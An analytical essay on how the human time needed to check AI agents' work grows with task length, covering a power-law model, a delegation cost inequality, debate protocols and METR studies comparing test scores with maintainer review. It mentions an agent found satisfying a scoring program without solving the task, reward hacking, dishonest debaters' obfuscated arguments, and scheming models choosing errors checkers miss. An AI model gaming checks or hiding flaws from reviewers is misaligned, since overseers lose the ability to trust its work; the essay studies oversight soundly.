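A developer who has measured the step in each kind of work knows how much longer the new model's tasks are, but not how much more effort they take to check. The horizon proposal needs a rule that links the two. A simple one that leaves room for different kinds of work is a power law:

V(t) = c · t^a

Here t is a task's baseline time in hours, V(t) is the human time needed to check the result, and c is the time needed to check a one-hour task. The exponent a sets how fast checking time grows with task length. If the time horizon doubles s times, the checking time for the longest tasks grows by a factor of 2^(as).

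The table follows a reviewer who needs 18 minutes to check a one-hour task. Three doublings later, the tasks take eight hours.

| Exponent a | Growth in checking cost | Time to check an eight-hour task | Kind of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none (1 times) | 18 minutes | Running a complete test or a proof checker |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 51 minutes | Sampling, or reading a summary |
| 1 | 8 times | 2 hours 24 minutes | Reading everything |
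| 1.2 | 12 times | 3 hours 38 minutes | Reading everything and tracing how the parts interact |

A developer can estimate the exponent, a, by timing reviewers at two task lengths. If one-hour tasks took 10 minutes to check and four-hour tasks took 25, checking time would have grown by a factor of 2.5 over two doublings, and a would be log2(2.5)/2, or about 0.66. The exponent may change on longer tasks. For example, a reviewer who can keep a small change to a program in mind may need to take notes on a large one.

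### What sets the exponent

The exponent is near zero when a checker can test the finished result without following the work that produced it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds Sudoku puzzles and large websites. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Mathematicians can similarly use a proof checker, a program that confirms every line of a formal proof. The program runs longer on a longer proof, but the person only has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted.

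The exponent also depends on what the checker wants to know. A visitor can see that a website loads, but finding out whether it stores passwords safely may mean reading much of its code. Someone also has to write the test, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that describing what a program should do in a formal verification tool's language takes at least as much work as writing the program. In that case, the effort of running the test doesn't grow with task length (an exponent of zero), but the effort of writing it does. Reusing one test on many results spreads out that effort, which is much more feasible for a standard puzzle than for a one-off research task.

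The exponent falls between zero and one when reviewers look at a smaller share of the work as tasks get longer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person checked in once a day. The agent's files formed a hierarchy, with each level briefly summarizing the one below. Over 438 sessions of delegated work, the system referred 25 matters to the person. Other AI sessions did most of the checking, carrying out 30 critical reviews and making seven critical findings, including a way to satisfy the scoring program without solving the task.

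Daily visits make c small, but they don't by themselves bring the exponent below one, since a twenty-day run needs twice as many visits as a ten-day run. The exponent falls only if the visits become rarer or shorter, relative to the work, as runs get longer. Nijkamp and colleagues also warn that unchecked errors compound over a long run while the summaries hide the evidence. They present their single run as proof that such a system can exist, so it doesn't give an estimate of how reliable the daily checks were.

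When a reviewer has to read everything, checking time grows in proportion to the length of the work, which is an exponent of one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If any passage could contain such a mistake, a reviewer working alone has to read them all, and a contract twice as long takes twice as long to read.

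The exponent rises above one when the parts of the work affect each other. Ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty parts form 190, so a reviewer who had to check every pair would do about four times the work for twice the length, an exponent of about two. Most work has far fewer interactions, so 1.2 is a more plausible illustration. Tracing errors has a similar effect. If the number of faults and the distance back to each fault's origin both grow in proportion to the length of the work, the total effort of tracing them grows with the square of the length. Wentworth's example is a product that works only if all 100 people on a project do their parts correctly. When it fails, finding out whose part was at fault would be a large and expensive project of its own.

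### When delegation saves human time

A checking cost is affordable or not only in comparison with doing the task by hand. Suppose that a person needs t hours for a task, that the model succeeds with probability p(t), as given by its success curve, and that the checker never makes a mistake. If a person redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected human time per task is:

V(t) + (1 − p(t)) · t

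Delegation saves time only if this is less than t, which simplifies to:

V(t) < p(t) · t

At the 50% horizon, checking therefore has to take less than half as long as doing the task for delegation to save time. The table shows the results for three checking times. Its last column gives the task length at which delegation stops saving time, which is where p(t), modeled as a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, has fallen to the ratio of checking time to doing time.

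| Checking cost | Human time at the 50% horizon | Human time at the 80% horizon | Length at which savings end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1t | 0.6t | 0.3t | 13 times the 50% horizon |
| 0.3t | 0.8t | 0.5t | 2.7 times the 50% horizon |
| 0.5t | 1.0t | 0.7t | the 50% horizon |

When checking is cheap, a manager can therefore profitably delegate tasks that the model usually fails. On tasks 13 times as long as its horizon, the model succeeds only one time in ten, and the value of those successes only just covers the cost of checking. In Ord's half-life model, the success rate falls faster on long tasks, so the longest tasks worth delegating are 3.3 and 1.7 times the horizon for the two cheaper kinds of checking.

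The manager could also have the model try again instead of giving the failed task to a person. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would take 1/p attempts on average, and the human time would be V/p. This is less than t under the same condition as before, but it saves more time. If checking takes 0.1t at the 50% horizon, the person would spend 0.2t per task instead of 0.6t. In practice, attempts are far from independent. On tasks that the model fails every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of those near its horizon, the manager would keep spending human time on checks without ever getting a success.

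Repairing a failed result can be faster than starting again. If a repair takes half as long as the task, the limit on checking time at the 50% horizon rises from 0.5t to 0.75t. Including the time spent writing the request, which the formula leaves out, would lower the limit.

If developers keep delegating tasks at the 50% horizon, p stays at one half, while the ratio of checking time to doing time changes in proportion to t^(a−1). With an exponent of one, the ratio stays constant, so if delegation is worthwhile for one-hour tasks, it is also worthwhile for one-month tasks. With an exponent of 1.2, the ratio rises by 15% each time the horizon doubles. A reviewer whose ratio is 0.3 for one-hour tasks reaches the limit of 0.5 after 3.7 doublings, when the horizon is about 13 hours. A reviewer whose ratio starts at 0.1 doesn't reach the limit until the horizon is about 3,100 hours, or a year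 and a half of full-time work.

### Errors that the checker misses

Real checkers accept some faulty work. Let m be the share of faulty results that the checker misses, and let each missed error eventually cost L times as much human time as doing the task by hand. The condition becomes:

V(t) < [p − (1 − p) · m · (L − 1)] · t

If a missed error only means redoing the task, L is 1 and the condition is the same as for a perfect checker. The next table gives the total human time at the 50% horizon for a checker who misses one faulty result in ten.

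| Checking cost | Missed error costs t | Missed error costs 5t | Missed error costs 11t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1t | 0.6t | 0.8t | 1.1t |
| 0.3t | 0.8t | 1.0t | 1.3t |
| 0.5t | 1.0t | 1.2t | 1.5t |

When a missed error costs 11 times as much as the task, delegation at the 50% horizon saves nothing even if checking is free. If a missed error costs 1,000 times as much, the checker can miss no more than about one faulty result in a thousand for delegation to break even. Safety work can easily involve errors of that size, such as an evaluation that wrongly clears a dangerous model for release. A full comparison would also count the cost of errors in human work, which would make delegation look somewhat better than it does in the table.

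If a checker catches every bad result but also rejects a share f of the good ones, the limit on checking cost falls to p(1 − f)t. With f at 0.4, the checking cost at the 50% horizon has to be less than 0.3t.

A reviewer can usually catch more mistakes by spending longer, so m depends partly on V. A manager's report of a low checking cost therefore means little without the miss rate. The miss rate may also change from one generation to the next. A more capable model may make mistakes that are harder to notice, and a scheming model would choose mistakes that its checker is likely to miss.

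### From the cost of one check to the total burden

The oversight burden B is the cost of one check multiplied by the number of tasks N and the share q of them that someone has to check:

B = N · q · V(t)

The number of tasks usually changes when their length does. If a company has agents do W hours of work, measured in baseline time, then N is W/t and the burden is q · c · W · t^(a−1). Suppose that W is 1,000 hours a week, that reviewers check every result, and that a one-hour task takes 18 minutes to check. A thousand one-hour tasks need 300 hours of review. If the agents do 125 eight-hour tasks instead, the burden depends on the exponent:

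| Exponent a | Weekly review of 125 eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 38 hours |
| 0.5 | 106 hours |
| 1 | 300 hours |
| 1.2 | 455 hours |

With an exponent of one, the checking burden doesn't depend on task length, so three doublings of the horizon leave it unchanged as long as total agent work, W, doesn't grow. But companies do give their agents more work. If W grew elevenfold, as agent work per researcher did at OpenAI, every figure in the table would rise elevenfold, whereas after three doublings the burden with an exponent of 1.2 is only about four times the burden with an exponent of 0.5.

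The obvious way to reduce checking time is to lower q, the share of results that reviewers check. Checking one result in ten takes a tenth of the time and still gives an estimate of the failure rate, but failures in the other nine tenths go uncaught. Sampling therefore suits work where a known error rate is tolerable, but not work where a single failure could be disastrous.

Some of the burden may also move to places where nobody counts it as review. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of verification shifts to deciding beforehand what the agent may touch, keeping records while it runs, and repairing the damage afterwards. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, but only six clearly showed where a person or a policy could stop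 the agent, four described an independent check of the results, and two explained how to recover from a bad action. The sample favored technically detailed documents, and companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. Still, the hours spent on permissions, logs and repairs belong in B even though V(t) leaves them out.

### The dispute over whether checking is easier than doing

AI alignment researchers have long disagreed about whether V(t) is small compared with t. In June 2022, Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify important work proposed by AI systems, such as contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought this didn't match practical experience in research and development, "where verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually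 every domain". He stated this disagreement, like most on his list, without supporting arguments. One familiar piece of evidence for his view is that reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing one.

Wentworth considers this belief the main source of his differences with Christiano, and thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about it. As evidence, he says that if he picked a random item in his house, such as a keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find flaws that he had never noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have no reason to fix these flaws. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws, because the people delegating it don't understand what they want well enough to recognize it.

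Wentworth also argues that most real problems are unlike those in NP, the class from computer science on which many people base the intuition that checking is easier. A computer can quickly verify a correct solution to an NP problem once someone supplies it. But Wentworth has no idea how to write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for his long-term values. He can check a biology paper for made-up data or misused statistics, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to establish whether its main result is correct, so reading for longer would barely lower the miss rate. A reliable check might require repeating the experiment, which would make V(t) about as large as t.

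Several replies accept the examples but deny that they matter for delegation. One commenter thinks Wentworth has shown only that making something simple is easier than verifying everything anyone could submit, whereas Christiano's claim compares making and checking things of the same complexity. Another points out that a good code reviewer who can't follow a piece of code asks for an explanation or a simpler version. The dangerous cases are those in which the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something, and the commenter expects these to be rare with a good reviewer. Computability theory illustrates both positions. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop running, but a reviewer can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop.

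Refusing whatever is hard to check keeps V(t) down, but it also rejects some good work, which raises f. This policy works best where a simple version of the work exists. It protects less against flaws deliberately hidden in code that looks simple.

Christiano and Wentworth are partly talking about different quantities. Christiano's claim is about V(t), and much experience supports it. For example, a person choosing a refrigerator spends very little time compared with the engineers who designed it. Wentworth's complaint is about m, because he says the buyer misses most of the faults. The delegation inequality depends on both. A missed fault in a keyboard does little harm, and the buyer is still far better off than anyone who tries to build one. The same miss rate could be ruinous in alignment research. Wentworth allows a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment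 work to AI, though he doesn't expect this to usually work.

Another commenter under the post suggested looking at how people argue about alignment now, as the closest example of judging such work. Researchers have found it very hard to agree, and the commenter expected Christiano to concede this but reply that superhuman debaters would help. Neither Christiano nor Wentworth estimates how checking cost changes with task length. They argue about the level of V(t) for ordinary work, while the horizon proposal also depends on the exponent.

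### How debate could keep the check short

Jan Leike explains in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people would struggle to evaluate an entire codebase written by a language model, because it could contain many subtle bugs. If a second model points to a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. But confirming one bug doesn't establish that there are no others, so the person is relying on the second model to report all the important ones.

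Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, turns this into a formal procedure. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, a person decides who has won, and developers train both models to win. This could save the judge time. Suppose one model presents a calculation of 1,024 steps with a wrong result. Its opponent asks for the value at step 512. If that value is wrong, the mistake is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. Ten such rounds isolate a single step, which the judge checks. A calculation twice as long needs only one more round.

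The original debate result, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it in their 2023 paper, covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the solution takes exponentially long. A judge with far less computing time can decide any of these problems correctly by watching a debate. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

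In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their procedure, one debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other points to one operation that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer and checks that operation. For a computation with a million operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits (20 for the pointer and three for the operation). Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit. On a graph of V(t), this would be almost flat, with an exponent close to zero for long tasks.

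Bits are a poor measure of a reviewer's time, though. The theorem applies to computations whose structure all parties know, where checking one logical operation is trivial. Checking one step of a research argument might take an hour, and a step in a long project might depend on more context than a step in a short one. If the time per step grew in proportion to task length, the exponent would return to about one, even if the judge still checked only one step.

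The 2023 paper addresses the assumption of unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. In the contract example, a person would judge the same number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. People make these judgements only during training. Once the models are in use, the developer accepts an answer unless the opposing model points out a flaw.

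For this to work, the models have to write out their reasoning completely enough that careful people could judge every step, given enough time. A programmer who worked this way would have to document why every piece of the code is correct. The person checking the work reads almost none of this reasoning, but the models still have to produce it. For conceptual research, nobody may know how to divide an argument into steps that people can judge reliably.

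### What the short check depends on

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by breaking a claim into smaller ones only where the opponent objects. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which divides an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the honest opponent can't find the false one, even if both sides know there is one. The judge then has no step to check. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose without prompting in debates between people.

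Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address this by changing the opponent's job. One model, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must pick one of the estimator's probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither model can locate it, the estimator can assign low probabilities throughout, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is wrong.

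In code review, the estimator might suspect that a large change contains a bug without being able to locate it. The prover would need enough tests to make a convincing case for the whole change, even if no single test was conclusive. To win, an honest estimator needs about as much computation as the prover, so it does not have to solve an intractable problem.

The guarantee that an honest prover can win depends on stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. A long proof in which every line has to be right can fail this condition. The procedure then rejects the argument even if it is correct, unless the prover finds a more stable way to make the same case. This raises f in the delegation inequality, which errs on the side of safety but leaves people with less usable work. An earlier version of the paper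 defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which three later co-authors found and corrected.

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi question debate's dependence on two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. They study a single untrusted model that carries out a long computation and consults human judgement at many points. The verifier wants to put only a few of those questions to a person, but the paper cites a proof that no procedure can do this for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer.

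A short check becomes possible if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong. One of their procedures then needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements, regardless of the length of the computation. It is secure against a cheating model with limited computing power. Their procedure for a cheating model with unlimited computing power needs more judgements when later questions depend on earlier answers.

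Robustness to errors gives a rough prediction of the exponent. Suppose a task involves n human judgements, with n proportional to the task's length, and the result is still acceptable if up to k of them are wrong. The verifier then needs on the order of n/k checks. If the work tolerates errors in 1% of the judgements, the verifier needs about 100 checks at any length, so the exponent is zero. If k equals the square root of n, then 10,000 judgements need about 100 checks and 40,000 need about 200, so the exponent is 0.5. If the work tolerates only one error at any length, the number of checks grows in proportion to n, so the exponent is one.

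Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with one person's answer means little. Developers can often create robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. This helps when individual judgements are unreliable, but not when the work has one decisive flaw, such as a misplaced comma in a contract or a line of code that lets an attacker in. Even if every reviewer would recognize the bad line on sight, checking 100 random lines of a 10,000-line program gives only a 1% chance of including it. A short check for that kind of flaw needs an opposing model that can find the line and has an incentive to report it.

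## Work that passes automatic scoring and work that passes expert review

The human time needed to check work depends on the kind of checking. A program scores every task in METR's first two suites, TH1 and TH1.1, so apart from the search for cheating, a 30-hour task takes no more human time to judge than a one-minute task. The exponent relating human checking time to task length is close to zero across these suites because METR chose tasks that a program can score. That choice excluded tasks whose results take an expert a day to judge, however typical they are of real work. When a model's horizon rises from one hour to twelve, the developer learns that the model can do longer tasks of the kind a program can score, but not how long a person would need to review twelve hours of other work.

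### Why the suites need automatic scoring

METR's *Research Update* (2025) explains that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human review. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, and METR runs each one six times, which gives 1,368 results per model. If a person took half an hour to review each result, one model would need 684 hours of review, or 17 working weeks, whereas a whole evaluation now usually takes one or two weeks. Long tasks would need the most time. At 18 minutes of review per hour of baseline time, reviewing the runs on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more would take at least 446 hours.

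Automatic scoring restricts what the tasks can be like. Kwa and colleagues themselves list the ways the tasks differ from real work, in a passage that Witkin quotes in his critique. A program can score only results in a suitable format, so the tasks are less open-ended and require fewer value judgments. None of them involves coordinating or competing with other agents. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee adds that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that goals may change during a project.

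These missing features probably make work slower to check as well as harder to do. To judge a change to a shared system, a reviewer has to know how the rest of the system depends on the changed part. If the goal changed halfway through, the reviewer can't judge the result by the original instructions alone. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the reviewer has to search for it more thoroughly.

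Automatic scoring also affects what models are good at. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and is easiest to apply where a program can check for success. METR therefore suggested that models might do better on tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024, but noted that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a selection bias in benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. If these sources are right, the suites sample the work that models do best as well as the work that is easiest to check.

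### An early comparison of tests and review

In August 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with expert review on 18 requests for fixes or new features, known as issues, from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the same issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored its work with the developers' tests, which the agent could not see. The agent passed all the tests for an issue 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points, which is roughly the rate expected from its one-hour time horizon on METR's task suite.

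METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's results by hand. They checked whether the code did its main job, whether it had adequate tests and documentation, and whether its formatting and general quality were good enough. None of the 15 was ready to merge into the project's code without substantial further work. Four had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do its main job correctly.

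METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's result mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The developers had needed 78 minutes on average to do the work themselves, so repairing the agent's version would save about 36 minutes, minus the time a reviewer spent finding the faults. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its own staff made them rather than the developers who knew the code.

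A sample of 15 is too small to show that the agent never produces mergeable work. If the true rate were 18%, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no mergeable results. But even that rate would imply a 50% horizon of about 14 minutes for mergeable work, assuming a slope of 0.6, while the test results imply about 44 minutes.

### What project maintainers accept

METR (2026) made a larger comparison with outside reviewers. It recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects, where they decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

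Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate as the standard for the models and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not accepted. The acceptance score, averaged across the models, was 24 percentage points lower than the test score, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Both figures count every patch that failed the tests as rejected.

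The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 reviews. A rough 95% interval runs from 55 to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%, so noisy reviewing is unlikely to explain all of it.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the problem. The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing patches than Opus 4, but its code quality was better. Most of the progress over these two steps came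 in the first when measured by tests, but more of it came in the second when measured by maintainer review.

Over the whole period, acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence of a slower trend. When it included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. In the estimate for scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

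METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code. However, METR made approval easier by asking them to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in every test-passing result it reviewed in 2025. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that later models might do better.

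The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. These are V(t) and t, so this kind of study could measure the checking exponent directly if the tasks covered a wide enough range of lengths. The tasks in this study were small, and the human-written patches changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 comparison.

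### The horizon for accepted work

A reviewer's rejections can shorten a horizon by much more than the acceptance rate suggests. Let r be the share of test-passing results that experts accept, and assume for simplicity that it is the same at every task length. The chance that a model produces accepted work is then r · p(t), which equals one half where p(t) = 1/(2r). On a logistic curve with slope b, the horizon for accepted work is:

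H_accepted = H · 2^(ln(2r − 1)/b)

The table applies this formula to a model with a 12-hour horizon on tests and a slope of 0.6.

| Share of test-passing work that experts accept | 50% horizon for accepted work | Doublings lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 12 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 6.7 hours | 0.9 |
| 70% | 4.2 hours | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.9 hours | 2.7 |
| 50% | none | no finite value |

METR found that experts accepted roughly half of the test-passing work from its five models. If that share were the same for tasks of every length, a model would have to pass the tests every time to reach an overall success rate of 50%, and it would have no 50% horizon. But experts probably accept a larger share of short work, because it has less room for faults, so there would still be a horizon at some shorter length.

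Expert review might instead reduce the odds of success by the same factor at every task length, which would shift the whole curve towards shorter tasks. A drop in the success rate from 60% on tests to 36% on review, about the size of METR's average gap, would make the horizon about three times shorter.

The step between two generations stays the same if both models have the same r, because the adjustment cancels. But if r rises from 60% to 70%, the horizon for accepted work grows by an extra 1.2 doublings under the first assumption. A limit of one doubling based on test scores would miss this improvement. If r falls, the test scores overstate the step.

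A developer could measure these effects by having experts review test-passing work at several task lengths. With about 100 reviews at each length, the developer could estimate the acceptance rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The reviews would take 450 hours for tasks of one, two, four and eight hours, assuming 18 minutes of review per hour of baseline time. The actual review times would also show whether that assumption is right for long tasks.

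### Tasks that need judgment

Some work has no test, such as the judgment tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research.

Models seem to be improving at one of them, designing new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The report doesn't explain how a model can be above the bar when staff found none of the designs useful. The bar may be lower than being useful to METR, or the two findings may cover different sets of designs.

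Either way, these ratings can't be converted into doublings of the time horizon, because they don't measure how performance varies with task length. To estimate a horizon for evaluation design, METR would need design tasks of many lengths, a baseline time for each one, a consistent standard for passing, and experts to read the results. At 18 minutes of grading per hour of baseline time, experts would need 72 hours to grade six attempts at a single 40-hour design, whereas rerunning the program that scores a 30-hour task in TH1.1 takes almost no effort.

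Noise in expert grading can also make a new model's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose that reviewers reject 32% of good work, as the maintainers did with the human patches, and never accept bad work. If a new model raises the true success rate from 50% to 65%, the acceptance rate rises only from 34% to 44%. With a slope of 0.6, this looks like 0.7 doublings of the time horizon instead of one. METR could correct for such noise in its patch study because it had human work that the projects had already accepted, but a new research question may have no such reference.

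The models did poorly at METR's other judgment task, scoring philosophical arguments, but that result depends partly on what counts as a correct score. If the experts who set the standard often disagree, a model may get a low score for siding with the wrong one, and even a perfect judge could not agree with them all. This task may be the more informative of the two for a developer who wants to automate the review of conceptual research, because it has the models do the reviewing.

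METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. This is partly because finding a trend takes many results from many models, and an expert has to judge each result.

### How far cheap checking could extend

Work that needs expert review today might not always need it. Programs can already catch some of the faults that METR's reviewers found, such as bad formatting. METR thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards.

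Some very long tasks already take little human time to check. For example, AI agents have written a C compiler, a task that would take a person weeks or months. A tester can find many of its faults by compiling existing programs with it and running them. This test takes little more human time than it would for a much smaller program, though it doesn't show that the compiler is secure or easy to maintain.

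Checking that takes little human effort extends furthest with formal proofs. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language for formal proofs. At one minute per line, a person working full-time would need about 145 years to read the original and nearly eight months to read the short version.

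A proof checker can confirm a theorem without anyone reading the proof. But a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true has to understand the argument, which takes much longer than running the checker. Most alignment research has no formal statement that captures everything people care about, so a proof could replace expert review for only part of that research.

A developer could have a model judge qualities that neither a test nor a proof can check, using a rubric, or list of criteria for good work. METR's reviewers used a simple rubric of five faults in 2025. METR suggests that if model judges can give useful scores for messier, more subjective tasks, the gap between automatic scoring and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier. It also saw agents make decent but incomplete progress on documentation, tests and code quality. These may be improving as fast as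 the core code, though they lag behind it. The philosophy results suggest that models are not yet good enough to judge conceptual work, but they might do better with narrower questions, such as whether the documentation covers every function.

Automatic checks can also become less reliable once developers train models to pass them. METR warns that optimizing for automatic scores may increase reward hacking without making the work more useful. A developer can watch for this by having experts review a random sample of passing work from each generation. If the experts accept a smaller share each time while the scores keep rising, the models are improving faster at passing the check than at doing the work.

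## What happens when people check long agent work

Most people who oversee AI agents today read the result, look through a record of what the agent did, or approve its actions one at a time. To find how their effort grows with task length, a researcher would time them on tasks of very different lengths while holding constant the share of errors they catch. Few studies vary task length, but several measure how long people take or how many errors they miss.

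### Checking a few minutes of agent work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent uses a web browser on someone's behalf. The system displays a trace, which is a record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

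The researchers first watched people supervise an agent on three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could correct the agent at any point, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Many participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive.

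The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Presentation | Judged correctly, all answers | Judged correctly, wrong answers only | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 57% | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 63% | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 77% | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

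The most accurate presentation was also the slowest, but the comparison is rough because each presentation came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the worst results.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison between the ordinary display and a new interface that combined the list of requirements with the full trace. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The new interface reduced the average time from 233 to 221 seconds. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48), which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement.

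The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two additional correct judgments with the new interface came from participants rejecting fewer good answers. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the other.

The agent's answers in this study were right half the time, as they would be at a 50% horizon. Under the delegation inequality, with a miss rate of 11 in 24, delegating loses time even when checking takes none if a missed error sets the user back more than about 3.2 times as long as doing the task by hand.

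The study can't show how checking time grows with task length, because all the tasks were short and the researchers did not compare longer traces with shorter ones. The soft time limit also kept people from spending much longer on a difficult answer. When checking time is fixed, people miss more errors in harder work. Many participants repeated the task in the browser, so checking took them about as long as doing the task themselves.

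### Why larger changes get weaker reviews

Programmers were reviewing one another's code long before AI agents wrote any, so their reviews provide a human baseline. They usually review a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for others to approve. If reviewers could simply put more effort into larger changes, a large pull request would take longer to review but would otherwise be no harder.

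Programmers try to keep code changes small enough to review well. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large. It also quotes a developer from an earlier survey who put the limit for a good review at 50 lines, and cites two studies, from 2017 and 2019, which found that reviews become less effective as changes get larger.

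Reviewers of larger changes may still find more problems in total, even if they miss a larger share. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an open-source project in which tasks that altered more code led to more changes during review. Suppose a 100-line change has two faults and the reviewer finds one, while a 1,000-line change has 20 and the reviewer finds five. The reviewer finds five times as many faults in the larger change but misses 75% of the total rather than 50%.

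*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) found that when large changes were divided into coherent parts, reviewers reported fewer false problems but found no more defects than reviewers of the undivided changes. In terms of the delegation inequality, splitting the work lowered f, the share of good work that a checker rejects, but not m, the share of faults that the checker misses.

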